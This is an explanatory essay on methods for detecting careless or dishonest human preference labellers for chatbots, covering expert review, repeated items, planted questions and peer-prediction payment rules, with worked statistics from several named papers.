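Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* shows that an identity check can exclude most of a survey's respondents. In November 2024 the center surveyed 11,114 American adults online and asked whether they would give their name and home address so that it could look them up in a commercial database of registered voters. 49% agreed, and the center found a match for 73% of those. A pollster who kept only the matched respondents would have discarded 64% of the sample.

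The people who refused to give their details seem to have been more honest than those who gave them. The survey had 15 yes-or-no questions, many about uncommon characteristics, so someone who answered "yes" to ten or more was probably not telling the truth. Among those who gave their details, 12% answered "yes" that often, compared with 3% of those who refused. Keeping only matched respondents raised the share of such answers from 7% to 12%. Some of the dishonest respondents had evidently supplied details accurate enough to produce a match, though perhaps not their own.

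Chatbot Arena doesn't pay its visitors, and logging in by email requires much less of them than giving a home address, so the numbers would differ. But the incentives are similar. If asked to log in, casual visitors may leave while people with a stake in the ranking comply, as with requests for written reasons.

People who leave rather than verify their identity may also differ from those who stay. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that "every increment of verification is an increment of surveillance". They expect undocumented workers, political minorities and people outside rich Western countries to be among the most likely to refuse biometric checks. A ranking without their votes might include fewer false accounts but still measure public preferences less accurately.

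Huang, Nasr and colleagues caution that the people who stay may also use the site differently once it stops being anonymous. Someone might ask about an illness or a debt on an anonymous site but not on one that has their phone number. The site would then collect fewer votes on such questions, and models that handle them well would get less credit.

### What outsiders can check in published data

If a company publishes every vote but leaves out the voters' codes, outsiders can recalculate the ranking and look for sudden changes in a model's results. But they can't tell whether 200 suspicious votes came from 20 accounts or from 200, so they can't repeat the comparison that distinguished a popular new model from a manipulated one.

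PRISM gives each participant a stable code, which allowed Ghafouri and colleagues to find cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges differently. But PRISM's participants wrote their own messages, so two people rarely rated the same responses, and an outsider has little direct evidence of how one participant's judgments compare with another's.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The dataset has many conversations per annotator, so an outsider can follow one annotator across prompts. For more than 2,500 prompts, at least ten annotators judged the same responses, so an outsider can also see how their judgments differ. Annotators explained their choices in 44% of cases.

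Even so, disagreement in this dataset is poor evidence of dishonesty, because its designers wanted people to disagree. They had found that ordinary sampling from chatbots produces responses that reflect similar values, so they prompted a model to write four responses that reflected different values. For example, someone who wants religious comfort after a death and someone who wants secular advice should pick different responses.

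A code also identifies an account rather than a person, so outsiders have to take the company's word that each account belongs to someone different. The company has some incentive to say so, as Westwood pointed out about Prolific. An independent auditor could examine the identity checks without publishing anyone's details, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

Codes that make votes easier to audit also make people easier to identify. A reader who recognizes one conversation, perhaps because it mentions an employer and a rare illness, can use the code to find everything else that person asked. Replacing the codes every month would limit how much a reader could learn, but it would also shorten the histories available to an auditor. If a hostile voter cast five votes in each of two months, the ten votes would appear under two codes, and the odds against each code would be 32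 to 1.

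## Checking paid annotators: expert review, repeated items and planted questions

Unlike Chatbot Arena, a company that pays annotators knows which worker gave which label, chooses the pairs they see, and can withhold pay for bad work. It can check their work by having an expert redo some of the labels, showing a worker the same pair twice, or planting questions whose answers it knows. *How Humans Help LLMs*, by Liu, Wang and colleagues, calculates how much checking the first two methods require, using a simple model of an annotator who is attentive only some of the time.

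### A model of attention

In this model, an annotator attends to each pair with probability η (the Greek letter eta). While attending, they report a random draw from the population's preference, so if 70% of people prefer the left-hand response, they choose it with probability 0.7. Otherwise they flip a coin. If p is the share of people who prefer the left-hand response, then

P(annotator chooses left) = ½ + η × (p − ½)

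In this example, an annotator chooses left 70% of the time if η = 1, 66% if η = 0.8 and 50% if η = 0.

Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute poor labels to exhaustion, lack of expertise and the temptation to save effort, without assuming bad intentions. They contrast the annotators in their model, who misreport at random, with the strategic annotators in other research, who misreport to sway the result.

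### Expert review

Suppose an expert labels the same pair and chooses left with probability p_e. The two labels match if both people choose left or both choose right. Adding the two probabilities gives

P(match) = ½ + 2η × (p − ½) × (p_e − ½) = (1 + cη) / 2

where c = 4 × (p − ½) × (p_e − ½). The value of c is close to 1 when the annotator and the expert both strongly prefer the same response. It is close to zero when either of them is nearly indifferent, and negative when they lean in opposite directions. Its average over all the pairs is c̄, so the expected agreement rate is (1 + c̄η)/2.

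If p is 0.7 and p_e is 0.75, c comes to 0.2. With c̄ at that value, an annotator who always attends will agree with the expert on 60% of pairs, and one who attends 80% of the time will agree on 58%. To tell these two annotators apart with a 5% chance of error each way, the company needs roughly

n = [1.645 × (√(a(1 − a)) + √(b(1 − b))) / (a − b)]²

items, where a and b are the two agreement rates and 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. For 60% and 58%, n is about 6,540. At 1,000 labels a week, the rate that the paper uses as an illustration, the expert would have to redo six and a half weeks of the annotator's work.

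The company must also know c̄, which depends on the annotator's tastes as well as the expert's. If an attentive annotator's tastes differ from the expert's a little more than usual, so that c̄ is 0.16, the two will agree on 58% of pairs. The company could not distinguish this person from someone with more typical tastes who ignores a fifth of the work.

A better-informed reviewer would need fewer items, so Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated a best case. They imagined a reviewer who knows the exact share of people preferring each response, and proved that however this reviewer analyzes n labels,

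chance of passing a bad annotator + chance of failing a good one ≥ ½ × e^(−nD)

where D measures how different the two annotators' labels are likely to be. They evaluated this limit on four preference datasets. For three of them (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback), it took between 100 and 500 items per annotator to bring the combined error down to what the paper calls a reasonable level. Most pairs in those datasets are close calls. The fourth, from Skywork, consists mostly of clear pairs and needed far fewer.

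Even those figures are optimistic, because the formula gives only a minimum. If 70% of people prefer the same response in every pair, D is 0.0037 for annotators with η = 1 and η = 0.8, and the combined error can't fall below 10% until the reviewer has seen about 430 labels. The best available test is to count how often the annotator sides with the majority, which should be 70% of the time if η = 1 and 66% if η = 0.8. By the formula for n, this test needs about 1,470 labels to reach 5% error each way. The population shares in the four datasets are also estimates from reward models or from ratings of individual responses, and UltraFeedback's ratings came from GPT-4 rather than people.

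The paper points out that a company that could afford several hundred expert reviews per annotator could have the experts do the labeling instead. The company would then need someone to check the experts' labels.

### Repeated items

The paper's alternative is a self-consistency check, in which the company mixes some pairs into an annotator's work twice and compares the two labels. This judges annotators against their own tastes, so it doesn't matter whether an expert shares them.

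Someone who flips a coin both times will match their first answer half the time. Someone who attends will match it with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ (delta) describes how unstable an attentive person's choices are. Combining the two cases gives

P(same answer twice) = (1 + (1 − δ)η) / 2

With δ = 0.2, attentive people change one answer in ten. An annotator who is always attentive will repeat 90% of their answers, and one who is attentive 80% of the time will repeat 82%. The formula for n gives about 198 repeated pairs, and the pass mark would be around 172 matching answers. For someone labeling 1,000 pairs a week, the repeated pairs add about a fifth to one week's work, and checking them requires no expert.

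Repeats need 33 times fewer items in this example. The gap between the two annotators is eight percentage points instead of two, and the number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, which explains a factor of 16. The rest comes from the match rates being closer to 100%, where they vary less by chance. Liu, Wang and colleagues show that repeats have the theoretical advantage whenever 1 − δ is larger than c̄. With c̄ at 0.2, repeats keep that advantage until attentive people change 40% of their answers.

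The formula assumes that an annotator who attends to a pair the first time also attends to it the second time. If attention were instead independent each time, the annotator with η = 0.8 would repeat only 76% of answers, and about 70 repeated pairs would be enough. The assumption may therefore make the check look weaker than it is.

The assumptions about δ are more troubling. An annotator who repeats 82% of answers might have η = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, or might attend to every pair and have δ = 0.36. The company can't tell these cases apart from the match rate alone, so it has to know how often attentive people change their minds. The paper says that δ should be reasonably small and uses 0.02 in its main calculations about pay, but it does not measure δ. It also reports that repeats did better than the best case for expert review over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on PKU-SafeRLHF. The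 limit on expert review was calculated from the real datasets, but the repeated labels came from a computer simulation that followed the formula, and no annotator labeled anything twice. If sincere choices are as unstable as some of the ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms, many people who read everything would fail to reach a strict pass mark.

Some careless annotators follow a fixed rule instead of answering at random, as did some of the workers whom Rizoiu and colleagues caught in the Reddit study. An annotator who always clicks on the left-hand response will give the same answer to every repeated pair and appear perfectly attentive. The company can catch this person by swapping the two responses the second time, but swapping won't expose someone who always chooses the longer response, which they can do without reading either one.

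### Choosing planted questions

Planted questions can catch the person who always picks the longer response, if the correct response is often the shorter one. They also need far fewer items than expert review, which needs so many because most pairs are close calls. If 95% of people and the expert prefer the same response, c rises to 0.81 and the number of items falls from 6,540 to about 190.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose a way to find suitable pairs. They want planted questions to have a nearly certain answer and to look like the rest of the work. A reward model therefore estimates, for every pair in the batch, the probability P̂ that people will prefer the left-hand response, and the software calculates

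certainty = |P̂ − ½|

The pairs with the highest certainty then serve as planted questions. They should be hard to recognize because they come from the same batch as the other pairs. The paper suggests that experts could review the selection before the company uses it. It recommends planting a few tens of these questions, or up to a hundred.

To test the selection, the researchers compared a Skywork reward model's predictions with the recorded labels in six datasets. For the tenth of pairs with the most certain predictions, the model matched more than 90% of the labels in most datasets. Two other reward models showed a similar pattern. But reward models learn from earlier preference labels, so a "correct" answer is one that earlier annotators would very probably have chosen, and an honest annotator with unusual tastes can get a planted question wrong. If honest people answer each planted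 question correctly 90% of the time, only 12% will get 20 out of 20, so the pass mark has to allow some mistakes.

Some pairs can't be used as planted questions because neither choice is clearly correct. The paper gives examples from HelpSteer, including two long answers to "What is the history of the bed?" Planted questions therefore measure only how people behave on easy comparisons, and the company has to assume that they take as much care over hard ones.

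If attentive annotators answer 95% of planted questions correctly, someone who pays attention 80% of the time will answer 86% correctly. Telling the two apart takes about 107 questions, which is close to the top of the recommended range. Fewer questions would identify only the least attentive annotators.

### Tying pay to the result

In the scheme that Liu, Cai and colleagues analyze, the company uses the planted questions to estimate each annotator's attention. Every annotator receives the base payment, and those whose estimated attention is high enough also receive a bonus.

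But annotators can adjust their effort in response to the test. More planted questions make the estimate of attention more accurate, so a fully attentive annotator becomes almost certain to pass. That person can then ease off a little, moving closer to the pass mark, and still collect the bonus. For this reason, extra questions help the company less than ordinary statistics would suggest. The researchers compare the company's profit with what it could earn if it observed attention directly, and prove that with n questions the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

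Liu, Wang and colleagues found that paying in proportion to the share of checks passed works better, at least in theory. This scheme has no pass mark to aim for, and its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks. Going from 100 to 400 checks would cut the shortfall to 25% of its original size, compared with 44% under the bonus scheme. Both results apply to large numbers of checks and annotators who dislike risk. If annotators care only about their average pay, the randomness of the checks costs the company nothing.

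### Ninety annotators on Prolific

Liu, Cai and colleagues tried planted questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific. Each person chose the safer response in each of nine pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. Two of the pairs were planted questions, and anyone who answered both correctly received a bonus of half the base payment. For 45 people, these were ordinary-looking pairs that a reward model rated more than 99.99% certain. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added sentence telling them which response to select, as in a typical survey attention check.

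The researchers then looked at the other seven pairs, which also had fairly clear answers.

| Type of planted question | Accuracy of people who passed both | Accuracy of people who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed either type of planted question did better on the rest of the work than those who failed, and the gap was wider for the ordinary-looking pairs. The paper concludes that these pairs are more effective at identifying good annotators. However, each person answered only seven other questions, and the 4.1-point difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Its standard error would be more than five points even if the passing and failing groups were equally large.

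The instructions may also have confused careful people. In one pair, someone asks how to make a former partner feel bad on social media. The first response advises against it, and the second explains how to do it. The task was to select the safer response, but the added sentence, at the end of the user's message to the chatbot, told participants to select the second. A conscientious person could have read that sentence as part of the conversation, chosen the safer response and failed the check.

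The experiment offered everyone the same bonus, so it does not show that the bonus made anyone work harder. The incentive was also weak because it depended on only two questions. Someone who flipped a coin on every pair would pass both questions a quarter of the time and earn 75% of the maximum payment on average. An attentive person who was right 95% of the time would earn 97%.

### Users and two unequal models

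These checks don't suit people who use a chatbot for their own purposes. OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two responses to the same message and asks which they prefer. Users are well placed to judge answers to their own questions, but they have no reason to choose carefully. OpenAI can't plant questions among messages that users write themselves, and it can't make users compare the same responses twice.

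Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, suggest generating the two responses with different models, one of which the company knows to be better. Li also worked on both papers about paid annotators, and the new model of behavior is nearly the same as theirs:

P(user prefers the stronger model) = ½ + η × (μ − ½)

Here μ (mu) is the share of comparisons in which fully attentive users would prefer the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, they choose it 74% of the time, while users who click at random choose it half the time. The method uses only the users' choices, not the text of the messages and responses.

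Cai and Li estimate η for each user with the same kind of algorithm that Dawid and Skene used for the anaesthetists. Here it alternates between estimating how attentive each user is and estimating how attentiveness varies across the group. The company can then discard labels from the users who seem least attentive.

For example, the paper considers a group in which 80% of users are attentive (η = 0.98) and 20% are casual (η = 0.2). With μ = 0.74, attentive users choose the stronger model 73.5% of the time and casual users 54.8%. A user who chooses it in 37 of 50 comparisons has a more than 99% chance of being attentive, while one who chooses it in 30 of 50 has a 38% chance. The company learns very little from three comparisons. A user who chooses the stronger model all three times has a 91% chance of being attentive, up from 80% before any comparisons.

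One user's choices aren't enough to determine both μ and η. A user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time might be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or mostly careless with η = 0.2 and μ = 1. In most of their analysis, Cai and Li assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and they suggest that engineers or language experts could estimate it from a few tens of comparisons. In their simulations, not knowing μ exactly made little difference to which users the method selected. This is unsurprising, because if μ is the same for everyone and all users have given the same number of labels, ranking them by attentiveness is the same as ranking them by how often they chose the stronger model.

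A bigger problem arises if μ differs between users. Someone who asks simple questions that both models answer well might sincerely prefer the stronger model only 55% of the time. With μ set to 0.74, the method would estimate this person's η at about 0.2 and discard their labels. The paper acknowledges that attentiveness is impossible to identify if μ can vary freely between users. It proposes grouping users by the subjects they ask about, or using a reward model to estimate μ for each user.

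Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, who gave up to 50 labels each. A user chose the response that a Skywork reward model scored higher when attending, and chose at random otherwise. They then trained language models by direct preference optimisation, once on all the labels and once on those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. They measured how often each trained model's responses scored higher than those of the original model.

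Filtering improved this win rate in all eight of their main comparisons, by between one and eight percentage points. In one typical case, it rose from 58% to 64%. A further experiment varied the difference between the two models that wrote the responses:

| μ | All labels | Labels kept by the filter | Labels from users who were truly the most attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
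| 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The filter relies on a difference in quality between the models, so it doesn't help when they are equally good. But if the difference is very large, one response in each pair is very poor, which makes training less effective. Real users would also have to put up with those poor responses.

These results show that the algorithm can find careless users whose behavior fits the formula. They are weaker evidence that it would improve a real chatbot, because the reward model both supplied the attentive users' preferences and helped evaluate the results. The simulated users all had the same tastes, so the filter never discarded anyone for sincerely preferring the weaker model.

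Chatbot Arena could apply the method without changing its battles, because they already show people responses from two models. But most visitors vote too rarely for the method to work, and the site's operators would need to know in advance which model was better, which the votes are supposed to establish. Removing users who prefer the lower-ranked model would tend to confirm the existing ranking, as discarding upsets would.

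### An annotator who works carefully and lies

All of these methods look for people who don't try. Suppose instead that a drinks company secretly pays an annotator to favor responses that mention its products. In one pair out of ten, exactly one response does so, and the annotator always chooses it. On the other nine they are attentive and honest. Assume that the drinks have nothing to do with quality, so that on these pairs the annotator agrees with an expert, or chooses the stronger model, half the time. Assume also that the annotator answers honestly whenever one response is obviously better. With the same values as before, the expected results are:

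| Annotator | Agrees with expert | Repeats own answer | Right on planted questions | Prefers stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, always attentive | 60% | 90% | 95% | 74% |
| Honest, attentive 80% of the time | 58% | 82% | 86% | 69% |
| Hostile on one pair in ten, otherwise attentive | 59% | 91% | 95% | 72% |

The hostile annotator scores higher on consistency than the honest one because they always apply the same fixed rule. They do equally well on the planted questions and earn the same bonus. On the other two measures, they score slightly below the attentive annotator but above the honest one whose attention wanders, so any pass mark that excluded the hostile annotator would also exclude the inattentive one.

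More checking would not solve this. The company would need about 26,000 expert reviews to distinguish 59% agreement from 60%, or about 3,700 comparisons between unequal models to distinguish the rates in the last column. Even then, it would learn only that the annotator's results match those of an honest person with η = 0.9.

The company can learn more by combining the checks. An honest person with η = 0.9 should repeat 86% of their answers and get about 90% of the planted questions right. Someone who does better than that on both but agrees with the expert less than expected is probably attentive and judging by a different standard. That standard could reflect a deliberate plan or a sincere preference for short answers. The checks can't distinguish between the two because they were all designed to accept any preference an attentive person holds.

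A consistency score can also be suspiciously high. If attentive people change one answer in ten, the chance that a given person repeats all 198 answers is about one in a billion. But a person with firm opinions may change answers much less often than average, and Liu, Wang and colleagues describe perfect consistency as the ideal.

The checks are still worth having, because carelessness is common and they are good at finding the worst of it. About a dozen repeated pairs or planted questions are enough to tell an attentive annotator from someone who always answers at random. This protects the trained model from a lot of noise and discourages people from taking the job without intending to read anything.

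Planted questions also limit what a hostile annotator can do, as long as the questions are hard to recognize. Someone who deliberately gave the wrong answer on a fifth of the clear pairs would miss about 24 out of 100 planted questions, compared with five for an honest person. Liu, Cai and colleagues note that annotators who work together can undermine this protection, and they recommend against using only a few questions, partly because that makes the system easier to attack. If the protection holds, a hostile annotator who wants to keep the job has to answer the clear pairs honestly. In the example, 900 of every 1,000 labels the company gets are careful, and the 100 given to please the drinks company are all on pairs where an honest person might have made the same choice.

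## Paying for honest reports that nobody can check

The annotator who took money from a drinks company passed every check because the checks were designed to catch carelessness. But the company that hired this annotator also sets the wage, and if lying reliably earned less than telling the truth, annotators who cared about their pay would be honest even where nobody could catch them. Deciding what to reward is hard because the company can't mark a contested label right or wrong, and it can't base pay on how good the trained chatbot is. As Liu, Wang and colleagues point out, that result arrives late, is noisy and reflects everyone's labels together.

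Economists have developed payment rules, called peer prediction, for reports that nobody can check. The rules pay people according to how their reports relate to other people's. Their mathematical guarantees of honesty apply only to people who care about nothing except the payment.

### Scoring a report as a prediction

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) explain in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* why the obvious rule, paying people for agreeing, fails. Suppose a buyer on eBay has a bad experience with a seller whose record is excellent. The buyer still expects the next customer to be satisfied, so a buyer paid for agreeing with that customer will report a good experience.

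Their alternative treats each report as a prediction of the next one. In their example, half of all products are good, 85% of customers like a good product, and 45% like a bad one. If the first customer reports liking the product, the organizer calculates a 71% chance that the next customer will like it too. If the first customer reports disliking it, the chance is 54%. The organizer then waits for the second report and pays the first customer

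score = ln(probability that the first report implied for the second report)

The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so people expect the highest score when the organizer uses the probability they actually believe. A customer who disliked the product believes the 54% probability. Miller and colleagues calculate that this customer can expect a score of −0.69 for reporting the dislike and −0.75 for claiming to have liked the product. The organizer can add a constant to make the scores positive, or multiply them to strengthen the incentive, without changing which report is best.

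Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to change their behavior. But claiming to like everything is also an equilibrium. If all customers do it, each scores ln 0.71, or −0.34, while honest customers average −0.63. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the reports no longer depend on what anyone experienced. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof for the simplest setting, in which two people answer one yes-or-no question. Any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium there and collects only their answers also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

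The organizer also has to know the 85% and the 45% in advance. A shop can estimate them from past reviews, but two new chatbot responses have no past reviews.

### Answers more common than predicted

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, does without that knowledge. Each person answers the question and also predicts what share of people will give each answer. The score is

score = ln(x̄_k / ȳ_k) + α × Σ_j x̄_j ln(y_j / x̄_j)

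Here k is the answer the person gave, x̄_k is the share of people who gave it, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for it. The first term is positive when the answer is more common than people predicted. The second term compares the person's own predictions, y_j, with the actual shares. It is zero if the predictions were exactly right and negative otherwise. The organizer chooses the weight α.

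Suppose 40% of people prefer the short plant-biology response. They predict that 35% will choose it, while everyone else predicts 20%. The average prediction is 25%, so choosing the short response earns ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47. The long response is less common than predicted, at 60% against 74%, so choosing it earns −0.20. With α set to 1, the prediction term lowers the totals to 0.46 and −0.31. The minority outscores the majority, which could not happen if the organizer paid only for agreement.

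People who prefer the long response still have a reason to say so, because they don't know the result in advance. They expect 80% of people to share their taste. They also expect the other 20%, who prefer the short response, to underestimate that share, which pulls the average prediction down to about 77%. So they expect the long response to be more common than predicted. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium in a large enough group whose members start from the same assumptions and update them rationally.

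According to MIT's *Bayesian Truth Serum* page, researchers have applied the method to artistic judgments, chess, medical diagnoses and political forecasts. It suits voting sites less well because it needs many people to judge the same pair, which rarely happens on Chatbot Arena. It also asks people for predictions as well as answers. Shnayder and colleagues prefer rules that collect only answers, because prediction forms are cumbersome and people are "notoriously bad at reasoning about probabilities".

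### Agreement beyond chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, devised a rule that needs neither predictions nor known probabilities, provided that people label several items. Shnayder and colleagues describe how it works. Two annotators label one item in common, and each also labels a separate item. They gain a point if their labels on the shared item match and lose a point if their labels on the two separate items match. Neither knows which item is which. On average,

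payment = P(match on the same item) − P(match on different items)

Suppose 80% of people prefer the left response on half the items, and 80% prefer the right response on the other half. Two honest annotators give the same answer on the same item with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. On different items they give the same answer half the time, so each earns the difference, 0.18, on average.

| Behavior | Match on same item | Match on different items | Average payment |
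|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Everyone always answers "left" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Everyone reverses their answers | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| One person has the opposite taste and reports it | 0.32 | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| The same person lies | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |

As the second row shows, this rule improves on the earlier ones by paying nothing to annotators who always give the same answer. Reversed answers earn as much as honest ones, but Shnayder and colleagues think this is unlikely to matter in practice, because everyone would have to coordinate and nobody would gain.

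An annotator with the opposite taste is a bigger problem. The theory requires any two annotators' answers to be positively correlated, but real tastes may not be. If Inge sincerely liked short responses while Ruth and Omar liked long ones, she would lose about 0.4 points per item by saying so and gain 0.4 by pretending to agree with them. The payment would lead an honest annotator to lie, and the labels would show a consensus that doesn't exist. Miller and colleagues suggest handling systematic differences by modeling types of raters, such as fans of action films and fans of romantic comedies. Organizers would infer each person's type from past ratings, which a first-time anonymous voter doesn't have.

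The payment is also the numerator of Cohen's kappa, so 0.18 corresponds to a kappa of 0.36. Zhao and colleagues' four careful students, with their average kappa of about 0.06, would earn 0.03 points per item if the two labels were equally common. The payment on a single item can be −1, 0 or 1, so they would need to label about 2,200 items before their average payment was two standard errors above what they could earn by guessing.

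The original rule can fail when there are more than two possible answers. If students grade essays from one to five, a grade of one makes it more likely that another student gave a two. Students could raise their pay under the original rule by agreeing to report "one" whether they think an essay deserves a one or a two. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades from online courses and found that the condition needed to rule this out held for only about a third of questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. Their version of the rule, Correlated Agreement, solves the problem by counting two different answers as a match when one makes the other more likely. The same change might be needed when people can vote for left, right or a tie.

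### Paying for comparisons

The multi-task rule treats items as interchangeable, so that one label carries no information about another. Comparisons aren't like that. If people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, built a payment rule out of this connection. To pay someone who compared A with B, the organizer finds one person who compared a third response, C, with B, and another who compared C with A. Let s be 1 if a person prefers the first response named and −1 if they prefer the second. Then

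payment = s(A,B) × s(C,B) − s(A,B) × s(C,A)

Someone who chose A over B gains a point if C beat B and another if A beat C, and loses a point for each of those comparisons that went the other way. The total is 2, 0 or −2. The paper proposes adding 1 so that nobody has to pay the organizer, but 2 would be needed. The reasoning is that a person who prefers A has some evidence that A is good and B is bad, and C is more likely to beat a bad response than a good one.

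The proof assumes strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B more than half the time and B beats C more than half the time, then A must beat C more often than either of those. The Bradley–Terry model has this property. The proof also assumes that people have similar tastes apart from random variation and that, before looking, they have no reason to expect either response to be better. Honesty is then an equilibrium. Among equilibria in which everyone follows the same strategy, it pays the most, though reversing all answers again pays the same. Chen and colleagues also prove that any payment guaranteeing honesty for all suitable sets of three comparisons must be this one, rescaled or with an added amount that the person's own answer can't affect.

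Each person needs to compare only one pair, which would suit Chatbot Arena. If A, B and C are models rather than single responses, the site already has plenty of linked comparisons. But the site also publishes a ranking, which gives voters a reason to expect one model to be better. Suppose the scores of A, B and C are 1.0, 0 and −0.5, as in the first section's example. C beats B 38% of the time but beats A only 18% of the time, so someone comparing A with B earns 0.39 on average by voting for A and loses 0.39 by voting for B, whichever response they liked. Anyone who could work out which models they were comparing would earn the most by following the published ranking.

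Chen and colleagues tested the rule on existing data by calculating what people would have earned. From one dataset, in which people had ranked ten kinds of sushi, they selected 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan and had spent more than five minutes on the task, because a more varied group would have fit the assumptions less well. They averaged each woman's payment over 100 random sets of comparisons. More than 75% of the women would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half when the researchers replaced all the answers with random ones. Random answers would also have earned less when everyone else was truthful.

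A second test used 1,892 members of the music site Last.fm. It applied a related rule that pays people for matching a friend's answer and charges them for matching a stranger's. On the question of whether they listened to Lady Gaga, 76% would have earned a positive amount, with an average of 0.37, while random answers earned close to zero.

These tests show that sincere answers usually earn more than random ones, but nobody was paid, so they can't show whether the payments would make people more honest. They also didn't include anyone who lied to promote a particular sushi or singer. Up to a quarter of the women would have earned nothing or lost money for reporting their real tastes, even though the researchers had chosen them for their similarity. Further tests in the paper's appendix, on less similar groups, also favored honesty. The paper calls the assumption of similar tastes reasonable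 for judging the quality of chatbot responses, though not for politics. The students' low agreement on open-ended questions suggests the assumption won't hold for every kind of prompt.

### When an easier rule pays more

The guarantees compare honest reports with lies about the same judgment, but annotators can also judge something else. Suppose everyone picks the longer response without reading either. Their choices always match on the same item and match half the time on different items, so they earn 0.50 each, nearly three times as much as the honest annotators in the table. They don't have to arrange this, because length is an obvious thing to go by.

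Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown raised this objection in a 2016 manuscript subtitled "Peer Prediction Makes Things Worse". As Shnayder and colleagues summarize it, people may do better by coordinating on some unintended feature than by telling the truth. The manuscript therefore recommends that organizers instead check a random fraction of reports against the truth. Planted questions can still catch someone who picks the longer response, no matter how many others do the same.

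Shnayder and colleagues accept that the problem is pervasive, and work out when it does no harm. Honesty remains the best strategy if the intended judgment produces more agreement beyond chance than any easier judgment would. That may be true when people sort photographs of cats and dogs, but it is much less likely when they compare essays on how to improve the education system. Planted questions don't help with the essays either, because such comparisons have no verified answers.

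Experimental results differ on how often people find such shortcuts. Shnayder and colleagues cite one 2014 experiment as compelling evidence that people settle on uninformative answers when these pay well, and another from the same year in which this did not seem to be a problem. They note that the second experiment let people choose from many answers, which would have made it harder for them to settle on the same one.

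Participants also have to believe that honest reports earn the most. They don't need to do the calculations, but they see the results. In the 80–20 example, an honest annotator breaks even on half of the shared items and loses a point on another 16%. Miller and colleagues warn that people may blame such losses on their honesty rather than on chance, and that few will check the proofs. They suggest asking independent experts or auditors to vouch for the system. They also cite a 1989 experiment in which people learned, with training and feedback, that honest reports earned the most under a proper scoring rule. A company could train its annotators this way, but a visitor who votes twice and leaves would learn nothing from the feedback.

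### People with something else to gain

All of these results assume that people want only the payment. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out, for example, someone who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more customers. Chen and colleagues likewise set aside people who are "intentionally distorting rankings". We therefore can't learn much about manipulation from these results, because they exclude everyone with a reason to change the outcome.

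Miller and colleagues address this by scaling the payments. Multiplying all the payments by the same number doesn't change which report is best, so the organizer can increase them until honesty is worth more than the outside gain. This works for any gain up to a limit the organizer chooses in advance.

Suppose the drinks company pays its annotator $1 for each label that favors its products. Under the multi-task rule, when the annotator honestly prefers the other response, lying lowers the expected payment from 0.18 points to −0.18, a loss of 0.36. Honesty therefore pays better only if a point is worth more than $2.78. At that price, honest annotators earn an average bonus of 50 cents per label. The labeling company must offer the bonus on every label, because it doesn't know which pairs interest the drinks company or which annotators it has approached. For 50 annotators with 1,000 labels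 each, the bonuses cost $25,000. The drinks company spends $100 to influence one annotator's labels on 100 pairs, and it could raise its offer to $2 per label.

On closer pairs, the average bonus stays the same but the risk grows. If people split 60–40 instead of 80–20, a lie lowers the expected score by only 0.04 points, so a point must be worth $25. An honest annotator would then gain or lose $25 at a time to earn an average of 50 cents.

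Accomplices weaken the deterrent further, because annotators who favor the same drinks agree with one another. In the 80–20 example, once about 26% of annotators favor the drinks, doing so pays as much as honesty on those pairs, even without the bribe. Miller and colleagues recommend waiting until the ratings are in before choosing at random whose reports to compare, and sending suspicious patterns to an outside expert. Random matching helps while accomplices are rare, but not much on a site open to Sybil attacks.

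Larger payments can still overcome small temptations, such as an annotator's mild loyalty to the chatbot they use at home. Such payments are also more practical when the stakes are low and the organizer knows roughly how large those stakes are.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of people. Its software shows one model examples of how two others answered past questions, then gives it one of their answers to a new question and asks it to predict the other's. The score, a difference between two log-probabilities, can be used to evaluate the models or train them. A developer who trains a model on such a score controls what the model is rewarded for, at least during that training, whereas a company that hires annotators can't control who else might be paying them.

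### Voters who aren't paid

Chatbot Arena doesn't pay visitors based on how they vote. Miller and colleagues observe that without payments every way of answering is an equilibrium, including honesty, because no answer earns more than any other. The theory therefore doesn't predict how unpaid voters will answer. Many may be honest because they have nothing to gain by lying, but a hostile voter can gain by lying without losing any payment.

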